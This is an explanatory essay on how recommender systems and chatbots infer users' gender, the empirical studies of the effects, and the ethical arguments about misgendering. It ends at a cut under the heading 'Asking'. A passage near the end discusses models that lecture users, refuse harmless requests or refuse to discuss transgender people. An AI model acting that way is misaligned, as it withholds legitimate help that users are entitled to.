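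A user's gender is easier to infer from more choices. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an experiment on Facebook likes in which accuracy for gender was about 60% with one like, 70% with five and 93% with about 250. A recommender can also speed up the inference by choosing what to ask. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up to *BlurMe*, presents a system that asks users to rate items selected because the answers will reveal private traits.

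None of this has to cause a wrong recommendation. A man who loves romances will have a profile like many women's, and the recommender will suggest romances, which is what he wants. The problem starts if the company infers a gender from his profile and uses that label, for instance to choose his ads.

### Taking gender out of a profile

One way to hide users' gender is to change the ratings in their profiles. *BlurMe* added ratings typical of the opposite gender to each profile. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) compares several ways of altering profiles by at most 10%. Removing items consistently did the most to stop a classifier from inferring gender, but it slightly lowered a score for how well the recommender ranks items.

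Gender was already hard to infer from one dataset, LFM-2B-100k, before the researchers changed anything, but it was much easier to infer from ML-1M, a film dataset. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise reports that film ratings align closely with gender stereotypes, which makes a user's gender easier to guess for anyone who knows the stereotypes.

Another approach changes the embeddings. *FedAU2* (2025) describes adversarial training, in which the recommender learns alongside a classifier that tries to predict gender from each user's embedding. Training minimizes

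recommendation error + λ × classifier error

with a twist. When the program works out how to adjust the numbers, the classifier receives the correction as usual, but the embeddings receive it with the sign reversed. The classifier therefore gets better at finding gender while the embeddings shift to hide it. The constant λ sets how much hiding gender matters compared with recommending well.

Yu and colleagues instead minimize mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

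I(x; y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x is the embedding, y is the gender label, and p(x, y) is the probability of seeing the two together. If x and y are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. No classifier can then do better than guessing from the overall shares of women and men. In the romance example, the single number carries about 0.07 bits of information about gender, out of the 1 bit needed to determine it. Yu and colleagues also limit how far each embedding can move from its original values, to protect the recommendations.

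It is hard to hide gender without making recommendations worse, because the same numbers carry information about both gender and taste. Erasing the romance number would hide some evidence of gender, but it would also remove information about who likes romances. Both methods also need gender labels for training, so a service that wants to hide its users' gender must first collect it from some of them or guess it. If the labels are only "male" and "female", they can't be used to check whether the embeddings still reveal that someone is non-binary.

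### Where recommender research gets its labels

Pinney and colleagues reviewed papers from 2017 to 2021 in five leading venues for research on search engines and recommender systems. Of the 598 papers they examined in detail, 73 used gender as a variable. Of these, 53 used people's own statements of their gender, 16 used labels from human annotators, and 7 inferred gender automatically or in some other way. A few papers used more than one source.

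This is a better record than that of text classification, where many labels come from names and photographs. The count of 53 may be a little high, since it includes papers that used public datasets in which the reviewers could only assume that people had stated their own gender. Of the 73 papers, 62 treated gender as binary without acknowledging any other possibility. The other 11 either admitted the limitation or added a category such as "unisex", but none had a category specifically for non-binary people.

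The papers most often used gender to describe the participants in a user study. Twenty-one used it to personalize results, and only two of those discussed bias or fairness. Another 20 used it to audit systems, for example to check whether women and men got equally good results, and seven predicted gender.

Pinney and colleagues support careful audits but advise against predicting gender or personalizing by it. They argue that personalizing by gender relies on stereotypes, which collaborative filtering was supposed to make unnecessary by learning each person's tastes. One of their examples is a system the Chinese company Baidu built for KFC restaurants in Beijing to suggest meals based on a customer's face. According to Baidu, it would offer a man in his early 20s a crispy chicken hamburger, chicken wings and a Coke, and a woman in her 50s porridge and soybean milk.

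Using gender in recommendations is easiest to justify for a new user who hasn't rated anything yet, because weak evidence of taste may be better than none. Pinney and colleagues reply that the system can create its own evidence. Suppose a site shows new female users mostly romances. Some will click on one because it's there, though they would have clicked on a comedy just as readily. The site then records that women like romances and shows them more. They say that nobody has established how often this happens, so it's a reason for caution rather than a demonstrated effect. A site could test for it by showing some new users a random selection.

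### What Twitter assumed about its users

People can sometimes look up the gender a company has assigned to them. In May 2020, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues posted a survey on Twitter (now X) that explained how to find it in the account settings. Over four days, 109 people replied, and 21 of them (19%) said the gender shown was wrong.

| Respondents | Number | Wrong gender shown |
|---|---|---|
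| Straight men | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Straight women | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Gay men | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Bisexual women and men | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Everyone | 109 | 21 (19%) |

The "everyone" row also includes smaller groups. The paper's counts of non-binary respondents differ slightly, but Twitter had assigned the wrong gender to at least three of them.

The researchers expected Twitter to mislabel gay men as women more often than it did straight men, and they considered this confirmed. The evidence is thin, because a difference between six errors in 24 and two in 25 could easily arise by chance. Respondents also chose to answer a survey they saw on Twitter, and those who had already noticed a wrong label may have been more willing to take part.

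On the other hand, 19% may understate how often Twitter guessed wrong. Sixteen respondents said they had given Twitter their gender, so Twitter didn't have to guess, and the setting was right for 15 of them. Among the other 93, it was wrong for 20, or about 22%. Some of the 93 may also have entered their gender and forgotten, since 61% of all respondents couldn't remember whether they had.

A larger survey, *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), also found that X assigned the wrong gender to women and LGBTQ+ users more often than to others. It covered 1,523 X users recruited through a paid survey site in November 2023. X stated on its settings page that if users hadn't specified a gender, it associated one with their account "based on your profile and activity". To see the assigned gender on a computer, users had to go through several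 menus and enter a password, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app.

A company has limited reason to fix such errors. The 2021 paper cites the argument that advertising can work despite a good deal of misclassification. A label that is right for four users in five can still make a campaign more profitable, and the company loses little by showing the fifth user an advertisement meant for someone else.

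### The same request in two styles

A chatbot may answer women and men differently because it has inferred their gender, or only because they tend to use different words or raise different topics.

*It's How You Ask*, by Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field, tests how writing style alone affects a model's answers. The researchers took 427 real requests for writing help from a collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. The version associated with women had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words like "we". The version associated with men was more direct and used "I". The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model.

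Requests in the style associated with women got replies with shorter words and easier sentences. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. GPT-4, the only model tested for formality, also wrote less formal emails and applications for these requests. The table shows GPT-4's averages. The grade levels, which estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, come from a repeat of the experiment.

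| GPT-4's replies | Style associated with women | Style associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job applications, grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Emails, formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Job applications, formality score | 66.0 | 67.7 |

These differences are statistically reliable but small. According to the paper's abstract, the replies were also shorter, but in the detailed results this is true only of GPT-4's emails, and that difference was no longer significant in the repeat.

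A plainer cover letter isn't necessarily worse. As a partial check, the researchers had GPT-4 judge which writer seemed more competent in 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters. It rated 67 pairs as ties, preferred the letter from the direct request in 25, and preferred the other letter in 11. No employers took part, so the effect on hiring is unknown.

The replies didn't simply match the style of the requests. Requests in the style associated with women had at least seven times the density of polite expressions, but the replies to both styles were equally polite. The complexity of a request explained at most about a third of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and usually much less.

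A more serious problem is that GPT-4 exaggerated the style. It rewrote a short request for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor to include "It's quite important to make it sound more engaging, don't you think?" People rated how real the requests seemed on a five-point scale, and these rewrites averaged 3.35, compared with 4.33 for the direct rewrites and 4.37 for real requests. Tag questions such as "don't you think?" appeared in fewer than 1% of the sentences in the real conversations. An ordinary woman's request would contain far fewer of these features, so the effect on the reply she receives would probably be smaller.

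In some cases, the rewriting also changed more than style. The original request about the sailing instructor didn't indicate the instructor's gender, but the version associated with women asked for a letter that brings out "her passion". GPT-4 had instructions to add pronouns, including "she" and "her". Some of the difference between replies could therefore come from the gender of the person in the letter.

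### Names that made no difference

When the researchers repeated the experiment, they added "Sign off as" and a name to each request, using the ten most common women's and ten most common men's names from the 1990 US census. The name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies, but the effect of style remained. If the models had inferred the user's gender from style and acted on that inference, a name like Mary should also have had some effect. The simpler explanation is that they responded to the style itself.

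The paper is inconsistent about whether the small Llama model handles names and style through a shared mechanism. According to the abstract, the model encodes both in the same "representational space", which suggests that it does. In the section on linear probes, a probe could tell the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%, and both accuracies peaked at the same layer. But the researchers conclude that the two kinds of information lie in largely separate directions within that layer. A layer represents many things at once, so finding both there doesn't mean that the model connects names with style.

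A man who writes "Maybe we could draft this together?" should therefore get the same plain reply as a woman who writes it. If women write this way more often, they would be affected more often, whether or not the model estimates their gender. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other three models by 2024, and newer models may depend less on how a request is phrased.

OpenAI had already tested names on a much larger scale in 2024. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests when the user's name suggested a woman and when it suggested a man. It used a language model to judge the answers and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 1% of cases overall. The rates were highest for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Both tests suggest that a name alone has little influence on most answers, but neither shows what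 happens when a conversation contains many gender cues.

### Hearing a speaker's gender

A voice usually gives a model much stronger evidence of perceived gender than a typed request does. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept speech and answer in text. When asked a speaker's gender, the models correctly classified 95.2% of female speakers and 83.2% of male speakers on average. The voices were synthetic, and the test included only two genders.

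The study tested whether the models used this information, both when a speaker asked them to and when it was irrelevant. Each test had four versions, which used either the speech or only a transcript, with or without a written statement of the speaker's gender. If a model behaves the same way with the transcript alone, the voice can't be the cause of that behavior.

In one test, speakers explicitly asked for an answer that suited them. Some questions were about products, such as razors, whose options differed only in the words "men's" and "women's". Others were about health and had answers that depended on biological sex. This table shows the models' average results.

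| | Products | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Female voice: chose the answer for women | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Male voice: chose the answer for men | 51.1% | 31.9% |
| Transcript only: chose the answer for women | 58.5% | 77.9% |

The models tended to choose the women's answer even when they had no information about the speaker, and a woman's voice raised that rate by only five to eight percentage points. When men asked health questions, the models chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, although they could usually classify a male voice correctly. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender in words, all eight models chose the correct answer most of the time.

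The other test measured unrequested stereotyping. The models heard a person speak and chose between a stereotypical continuation and one that went against the stereotype. The results were close to those with the transcript alone, with the voice raising the share of stereotypical choices by an average of 2.1 points for women and lowering it by 1.4 points for men. Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that most of the stereotyping comes from the underlying text model. Adding a written statement of gender to the speech raised the share by 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men, though the prompt included no instruction to use it.

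A model can recognize a speaker's gender when asked and still make little use of it in an answer, so classification accuracy is not a reliable way to judge whether a product treats women and men alike. Even a model that never hears a voice may produce stereotypes.

Another limitation of the health questions, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the medically relevant trait is biological sex, while a voice is at best a clue to perceived gender. A transgender man with a deep voice might need the answer that the test counts as wrong for him.

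### Film recommendations after a chat

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested what happens when several cues build up over a conversation. GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios, each with versions that differed only in the cues. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue associated with women, such as a hobby or a food. Another version used cues associated with men, and a neutral version had none. Other versions suggested a race or an age. None of the versions named the user's group. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

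The researchers gave these conversations to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral version, and how many of the films GPT-4o classified as stereotypical for the group. In Llama 3 8B, the cues for women and for men both shifted the recommendations significantly. In Mistral 7B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, at least one of these two sets of cues did. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child had a significant effect in all five models, while cues suggesting a white user had no significant effect in any.

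They then looked inside the models for a matching change. For each pair of conversations, they subtracted the neutral activations from the cued ones:

ΔA = A(with cues) − A(neutral)

Recommendations tended to change more when this difference was larger. For the cues associated with women, the correlation between its size and the increase in stereotypical films was 0.66 in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B and 0.69 in Qwen3 14B, but only 0.26 in Phi-4.

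Next, the researchers averaged these differences to find a direction for gender and removed it from the activations while the model was writing. In conversations with cues for both race and gender, this cut the share of gender-stereotypical films in Mistral's lists by 16.9 percentage points, or nearly one film per list of five. The share of race-stereotypical films hardly changed. In Llama, removing the gender direction didn't reduce gender-stereotypical films. Telling a model to ignore demographics was usually less effective, and in Mistral it sometimes moved the recommendations further toward the stereotype.

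The experiment can't separate a response to the topic from a response to the user's supposed identity, and Yan and colleagues don't claim to have found a hidden gender label that controls the recommendations. A user who mentions a ballet class might get a film about dancers because of the ballet, whatever gender the model infers. The activations would still differ from those for the neutral version, and removing the difference would still change the films. In the real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, group differences in advice were small, and topic was by far the stronger influence.

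Gendered cues can change a model's answer even if the model hasn't inferred the user's gender. A man who takes ballet classes and hedges his requests may get the film recommendations and email drafts that many women get, even from a model that would correctly identify him as a man if asked.

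## Why assigning the wrong gender is treated as a harm

The distinction between representational and allocative harm helps to tell apart cases in which a system assigns someone the wrong gender. A man who gets film recommendations meant for women may enjoy the films, but a chatbot that calls a woman "sir" may hurt her even though she loses no money or time.

A chatbot that wrongly calls a user "sir" does representational harm, which lies in how a system classifies someone. A site that shows a well-paid job only to users it has labeled male does allocative harm, because the women who never see the job lose the chance to apply.

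Some researchers define representational harm more narrowly. Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, classify the harms that language models may do to transgender and non-binary people. They adopt a definition under which a representational harm must reproduce an unjust social hierarchy. By that definition, a chatbot that calls a cisgender man "ma'am" has made a mistake but probably hasn't done representational harm.

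One wrong label can cause both kinds of harm. McNamarah's law review article *Misgendering* (2021) mentions a cisgender woman who was sent to a men's jail because a nurse mistook her gender. Engineers have proposed automating similar decisions. Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) describes proposals for face classifiers that would trigger an alert when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom or changing room. At the error rate that *Gender Shades* found for IBM's classifier in 2017, such an alarm would have gone off for about one in three darker-skinned women entering a women's bathroom.

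### The main argument

Philosophers and legal scholars have supplied the parts of an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. People have authority over their own gender.
2. A system that assigns a gender to someone overrides that authority.
3. If the gender is wrong, this demeans the person, or treats people like them as if they didn't exist.
4. A system repeats the mistake, both across many people and with the same people over time.
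5. Assigning the wrong gender therefore harms people, and a widely used system can do more of this harm than any one person could.

McNamarah's claim about authority draws on the philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher, who holds that people have "first-person authority" over their gender. Someone who dismisses a transgender woman's account of herself gives her word too little credit because of who she is, which philosophers call testimonial injustice.

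Kapusta (2016), in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, argues that misgendering raises an ethical question as well as a factual one. Kapusta imagines Laura, a transgender woman of about 55 whose doctors have advised her against surgery and whom most strangers take for a man. A doctor calls her a man while checking her for prostate cancer. Laura objects on ethical grounds, because the remark concerns who she is and how others should treat her. The doctor knows more about anatomy than she does, but she isn't disputing the anatomy, and medical expertise doesn't settle the ethical question.

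People's authority over their own identity may have limits. A person can claim to be a true patriot and be wrong, and critics ask why gender should be different. Gender inference doesn't depend on the answer, because a chatbot that has read the word "wife" has almost no evidence against the user's own account, and even weak authority outweighs its guess.

If the user hasn't mentioned their gender, it is less obvious that a guess overrides anything. In *He/She/They/Ze*, Dembroff and Wodak (2018) distinguish denying a person's gender, which means putting them in an opposing category, from failing to affirm it. They argue that people have a duty not to deny anyone's gender, but no general duty to affirm it. It's fine to refer to a woman by her name or professional title, and Finnish and Hungarian speakers don't wrong anyone by using one pronoun for everyone. Few people feel slighted that English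 pronouns don't affirm their religion.

On this view, a chatbot does users no wrong by never assigning them a gender, but it denies a woman's gender if it writes "an honest man" on her behalf, even if she never mentioned her gender.

Neutral words can still deny a person's gender if a speaker uses them selectively. Dembroff and Wodak discuss the writer Julia Serano, a transgender woman who objects when people use gender-neutral pronouns for her but "she" for cisgender women. The contrast implies that she isn't really a woman. Gemini's use of "they" for a male florist, but not for men in stereotypically male jobs, has a similar problem.

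### Four reasons why it is wrong

Dembroff and Wodak begin with a 2015 case in which the Australian politician Mark Latham referred to Group Captain Catherine McGregor, a transgender woman, as "he". They give four reasons why this was wrong, then argue that enough of these reasons apply to make it wrong to call the rapper Angel Haze, who is agender, either "he" or "she".

One reason is that calling McGregor a man disrespects her and other transgender women. Another is that it implies it is acceptable to exclude her from women's bathrooms, social groups and scholarships. Few resources exist specifically for people like Haze, so there is less to withhold, but calling Haze "he" or "she" suggests that nobody needs to create them.

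A third reason is that gender affects how others interpret what a person does. Dembroff and Wodak compare gender to a blueprint. A woman can follow or defy the norm that women shave their legs, but only if people recognize her as a woman. Calling McGregor "he" takes both options away. Similarly, the man in the dashboard study who asked about an outfit kept getting suggestions for dresses.

The last reason is that misgendering reinforces the ways of thinking behind the other problems. Dembroff and Wodak say it would have been much better if Latham had muttered his remark to himself, but still bad, because private habits of speech affect what people say in public. Similarly, a classifier's hidden label doesn't insult the user, but a company can still act on it, and researchers can build the next system on the same assumptions.

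Keyes looked for such assumptions in 58 papers on recognizing gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physiological.

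A program built on all three assumptions can represent a transgender person's gender correctly only by accident. Keyes also examined 12 papers that used such programs to study people's interactions with technology, and found that none discussed the problem. The sample came from leading journals and conferences and ended in 2017, so it doesn't show what researchers assume today.

Kapusta argues that misgendering can also damage self-respect, a person's sense that their own plans are worth pursuing. Being a woman may be central to how a transgender woman wants to live. If others persistently classify her as a man, she may lose confidence in that plan and in her ability to make any others. Because this harm comes from repeated misgendering, the argument applies better to a system that someone uses every day than to a single wrong pronoun.

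### How mistakes add up

Ungless and colleagues distinguish harms visible in one response from harms that appear only across many. A slur is harmful the first time a model produces it, while one story about a thin transgender character is harmless unless the model almost never writes about fat transgender characters, which gives a distorted picture. Assuming a gender can cause either kind of harm. "Sir" may hurt the person who reads it. A slight preference for "he" in stories about doctors does no noticeable harm to any one reader, but it can matter when millions of people read them.

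The total number of mistakes also doesn't show how they are distributed among users. Suppose a chatbot uses a gendered word for its user in every conversation and gets it wrong 5% of the time. It might misgender every user in one conversation out of 20, or one user in 20 every time. The second pattern is probably closer to reality, because people who write in a way more typical of another gender tend to keep doing so. In the Dutch Twitter game, the crowd and the program were wrong about many of the same users.

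If many products rely on the same model, a person it misgenders may face the same mistake in each of them, whereas human strangers also make mistakes but don't all make the same ones.

### Evidence of distress

Whether misgendering is wrong and whether it causes suffering are different questions. *What is the wrong of misgendering?*, a philosophical blog post on Justice Everywhere, assumes that the distress it causes is psychological harm and asks what makes misgendering wrong. Kapusta also explicitly assumes that misgendering causes harm, citing research on microaggressions, everyday slights against members of marginalized groups. That research links repeated slights to anxiety, depression and chronic health problems, but much of it concerns other groups and other kinds of slight.

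In two studies, published in 2015 and 2018, the psychologist Kevin McLemore asked transgender people how often others misgendered them and how it made them feel. People who reported more misgendering also tended to report more distress. Frequent misgendering may cause distress, but surveys like these can't establish that it does. Distressed people may notice or remember more misgendering, and people whose family and colleagues often misgender them may also face other hostility.

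*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) cites a US survey of transgender people in which 41% of respondents had attempted suicide at some point. Among those whose colleagues regularly misgendered them, the rate was 56%. This comparison doesn't establish that misgendering caused the difference, because such workplaces are probably hostile in other ways and the figures don't show whether the attempts came before or after the misgendering.

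Cisgender people seem to react less strongly to misgendering. McNamarah reports that they find it trivial while transgender and non-binary people find it stigmatizing, but the source for this is one undergraduate thesis. In a classroom exercise described in a published account, even cisgender students became uncomfortable when others used the wrong pronouns for them. McNamarah also notes that some transgender and non-binary people don't regard misgendering as harmful. In one study of non-binary people, reactions varied and some people accepted it.

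All of this evidence comes from encounters between people, but Hamidi and colleagues asked about automatic gender recognition by machines. They interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, including non-binary people and three people who worked in technology. The interviewers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, and chose examples that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

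The participants' views were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that a machine could recognize something as subjective as gender, and worried about privacy and about what would happen if it got their gender wrong. The study had 13 participants, most of whom had seen a recruitment notice in a Facebook group or community center, so it can identify concerns but can't show how common they are. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people don't always predict their own reactions well.

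The participants' accounts of their own lives are firmer evidence. Three non-binary participants said that strangers never got their gender right. One participant said he leaned forward or wore longer clothes to hide his chest, and found this exhausting. Two who usually had no trouble in person had been misgendered over the phone or in voice chat.

Five participants said that technology, and especially being online, gave them more control over how others saw them. One, for instance, could choose his avatar but couldn't control everything in real life. Automatic gender inference threatens that control because it can use a person's voice, face or writing instead of the avatar they chose.

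In 2021, Sunipa Dev and colleagues surveyed non-binary people about the harms of language technology that treats gender as binary. As Ungless and colleagues summarize it, the resulting paper describes erasure as a cycle. Models learn from text that rarely mentions non-binary people, and people take the output as true and then write more text that leaves non-binary people out. This is plausible, but a survey can't measure how much models contribute to erasure.

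The 2025 taxonomy is the largest of these studies of language technology. Ungless and colleagues surveyed 120 transgender and non-binary people in the United States, then held five workshops with 20 people they regarded as experts from the community. Participants in each workshop grouped the harms in their own way, and the researchers merged the results. More than half of the harmful behaviors in the final taxonomy were representational. The taxonomy also covers worse service, risks to safety and mental well-being, effects on society, and lost access to things like jobs, health care and housing.

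Because participants helped define these harms, the taxonomy is a good guide to what transgender and non-binary people worry about. It doesn't show how often the harms occur, and most of it concerns what models write about transgender people rather than how models address them.

None of these studies compares how people react to being misgendered by a machine with how they react to the same mistake from a person. A machine's mistake might hurt less because there is no contempt behind it, or more if people take a computer's answer to be objective. An experiment could test this by showing participants identical messages and varying only whether they came from a chatbot or a human agent.

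### Exposure

A correct guess can also cause harm, by outing someone. McNamarah defines outing as revealing a person's current gender, or the gender assigned to them at birth, without their consent. Suppose a transgender man uses a chatbot to write to relatives who don't know about his transition. The chatbot correctly infers from earlier conversations that he is a man and uses masculine words for him in the letter. The letter outs him to his family, so he no longer gets to decide when to tell them.

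Assigning someone the wrong gender can also reveal that they are transgender. McNamarah describes a student at Shawnee State University who had told only close friends and, when necessary, administrators that she was transgender. A professor refused to use female titles and pronouns for her in class, which revealed it to her classmates. People exposed this way can lose their jobs or face physical danger. One workshop participant in Ungless and colleagues' study made the same point about a system that uses a person's former name.

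Correcting a mistake about one's gender may require disclosing private information. Dembroff and Wodak give the example of Asher, a graduate student who is a transgender man but whom most people take for a woman. His new advisor calls him "she" in front of others. He can correct the advisor and reveal that he is transgender, or stay silent and let a falsehood stand. Someone using a chatbot in private faces less risk, but has the same choice if a colleague can see the screen or the company stores the correction.

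Disclosure can also change the answers a user gets. Ungless and colleagues cite earlier research that found models were more likely to produce toxic text when a prompt disclosed a transgender or non-binary identity. They also asked a model for five story ideas for a play about a transgender person named Alex, who uses "he". All five ideas were about his identity, but none were when the prompt left out the word "transgender".

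### Stereotypes and missing options

A system can give anyone stereotyped service, including a cisgender person whose gender it has guessed correctly, like the woman who gets timid salary advice. Some models gave simpler replies to requests written in a style associated with women, which could have a similar effect without any guess about gender.

Dembroff and Wodak explain why someone might object even to an accurate stereotype. A woman with a strong Texan accent may mind when people assume they know her politics, even if they're right, because she would rather decide for herself how others interpret her. A user might similarly dislike a shopping site showing her cosmetics because it has labeled her a woman, even if she wants them.

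Binary forms can exclude people even when no system infers their gender. If a sign-up page offers only "male" and "female", a non-binary person must choose a wrong answer or leave. Hamidi and colleagues cite a study of the ten most popular social networks at the time, which found that most used binary categories in their underlying systems. On such a site, a user could choose a non-binary label for their profile and still appear as a man or a woman in the data used for advertising.

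Keyes argues that when designers leave transgender people out, those people have to fight for inclusion in things as basic as medical systems and bathrooms. Binary records also hide the exclusion, because a company that records only two genders will find no non-binary users in its data and may conclude that it has none.

Most of the people an inaccurate system mislabels are cisgender, because there are so many more of them. McNamarah argues that a mistake about a short-haired cisgender woman usually means less, because it doesn't imply that she belongs to a group others look down on. That is a good reason to expect the mistake to be less insulting, but if she misses a job advertisement because a site labeled her male, she loses as much as any other woman who misses it.

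### "A machine means no insult"

Dembroff and Wodak argue that misgendering can express disrespect without intent, though they agree that intent makes it worse. The usual definition of a microaggression also covers unintentional slights. Both points are replies to the possible objection that disrespect requires an attitude, which a program that multiplies word counts by weights does not have.

This reply is less convincing for machines than for people. A person who unintentionally calls a woman "sir" may still reveal an assumption about how women should look. A model's output may reflect such assumptions in its training data, but it's less clear who is expressing them to the user. The objection therefore weakens the case that a machine insults people, but not the case for the other harms, since a letter that outs someone has the same effect whether a person or a machine wrote it.

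Developers also have responsibilities. McNamarah distinguishes accidental from negligent misgendering. An old friend who uses a former pronoun out of habit is less to blame. Someone who calls a stranger "sir" based on appearance is negligent because they could have asked. A developer who has months to decide whether a chatbot should guess, and knows that it will sometimes be wrong, is more like the second person. How negligent the choice is depends on how easily the developer could have avoided the guess, which is usually easy in English but may not be in Polish or Hebrew.

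### "Most errors are trivial"

McNamarah answers this objection with history. For a long time, White people in the American South addressed Black adults by their first names or as "boy". When a Black woman's legal challenge to this practice reached the Supreme Court in 1964, Alabama argued that the justices shouldn't have to concern themselves with "rules of etiquette". In 1973, a California court called a rule about women's titles "a discrimination so trivial". Few people today would accept Alabama's description, and McNamarah thinks the same kind of misjudgment is happening with gender.

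The history shows that a form of address can do serious harm as part of a wider pattern of mistreatment, but not that every wrong form of address is serious. The Southern custom was deliberate, and Black people had little power to object. A chatbot's mistaken "sir" is usually unintentional, and the user can correct it or end the conversation.

Many individual errors are trivial, particularly those involving cisgender users. Errors are harder to dismiss when the same person meets them repeatedly or can't correct them, or when something else depends on the label. An average error rate alone doesn't separate these cases from the trivial ones.

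### "Language should follow sex"

Some people hold that words like "he" and "woman" describe biological sex. To them, calling a transgender woman "she" is inaccurate, and a brief in one US lawsuit described it as a lie. On this view, a system that calls her "he" has made no error and so has not misgendered her.

Dembroff and Wodak reply that accuracy isn't enough to make a word permissible. They argue that even if gender were different from gender identity, calling McGregor "he" would still be offensive and imply that she may be kept out of women's spaces. Her chromosomes don't affect whether those results are acceptable. Kapusta makes a similar argument about Laura, whose complaint to her doctor is moral rather than biological.

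These replies won't persuade someone who thinks that speaking truthfully about sex matters more than the offense it causes, or who disagrees about who should have access to women's spaces. Because the disagreement is partly about values, better evidence of distress wouldn't fully resolve it.

People disagree about whether gendered words should follow a person's sex or their gender identity, but this matters little for most errors in gender inference. A text classifier can observe neither sex nor gender identity. Most of the users it mislabels are cisgender, and calling a cisgender woman a man is wrong on both views. The two sides disagree mainly about transgender and non-binary users, and even for them, leaving out gendered words asserts nothing that either side considers false.

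Sex does matter for some questions. A transgender woman may need advice about prostate cancer, and a system given only her gender might leave it out. A chatbot can avoid this by asking about the relevant organ or medical history. That information is also more useful than gender for a cisgender man who has had his prostate removed.

### "AI developers worry about this too much"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples is a model's answer that a user should not misgender another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order also lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it associates with ideological bias. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on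 applying these principles to purchases. The order concerns government purchases and doesn't set rules for the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

The answer about nuclear war was bad, and philosophers who defend a duty not to misgender don't have to accept it. Dembroff and Wodak say explicitly that such duties have exceptions and that other moral reasons can outweigh them, so treating the duty as absolute misrepresents their position. The example also concerns what a user may say about someone else, which doesn't bear directly on whether a system should guess the user's own gender.

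Developers could still give misgendering too much weight in ordinary cases, for instance by making models lecture users or refuse harmless requests. The 2025 taxonomy gives this concern some support. Ungless and colleagues asked the workshop participants which harms developers should address first. Based on the answers, the researchers advised developers to contradict harmful input, represent a wider range of transgender and non-binary people, prevent misinformation such as unsafe medical advice, and resist the political use of transgender identities. Avoiding wrong pronouns was not among these priorities. The participants also complained about models that refuse to discuss transgender people at all, since a refusal implies that the subject is taboo.

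The order's own principles don't support guessing, either. Under its truth-seeking principle, models should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. If a user hasn't mentioned their gender, a model that calls them "sir" or "ma'am" is presenting a guess as fact.

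## Asking, abstaining and correcting

A chatbot that never uses gender can't misgender its user. It can still answer many requests just as well, since the answer to a question about credit scores or muddy boots doesn't depend on the user's gender.

Some developers might still want to guess a user's gender to choose a suitable tone. In *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had people look for an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot that was either warm and encouraging or brief and businesslike. Users of the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation and found the embassy more often, though people who got plain written directions and no chatbot did best. The researchers found no significant evidence that the style affected women and men differently. They saw some patterns they think deserve another test, so a modest difference may exist, but the experiment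 gives developers no reason to guess gender before choosing a tone.

### Neutral wording

Neutral wording is easy in English. A system can use "you", a name, a word like "resident", or "they" for someone whose gender is unknown. The main risk is using "they" for people who have stated other pronouns.

Sitaram and colleagues consulted native speakers of several languages for their meeting-summary instructions. The speakers rated their agreement with an existing guide to inclusive writing from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.2, with Welsh at 4.8, English at 4.7, Croatian at 3.9, German at 3.7 and Hebrew at 3.4. One Croatian speaker compared the exercise to putting a jet engine on a Harley-Davidson. Finnish and Turkish speakers questioned the need for it, since their languages are already largely gender-neutral.

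The revised German instructions use some common techniques. They tell the model to prefer gender-neutral role nouns, such as those ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*, and to use plurals or the polite "you" (*Sie*). It can also drop a possessive, so that "his document" becomes "the document". When it writes about a real person, it should use the pronouns that person prefers.

Of the people the researchers consulted, 76% had training in linguistics and only 2% described themselves as non-binary. The ratings may therefore reflect what language professionals find acceptable more than what misgendered users want. What people find acceptable can also change. The Swedish neutral pronoun *hen* was proposed in 1966, and some media outlets banned it as late as 2012, but it is now in the dictionary.

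In some languages, rewording is of limited help. A Polish letter can avoid gendered verbs by staying in the present tense, but not if the writer has to describe what they did in their last job.

### Asking

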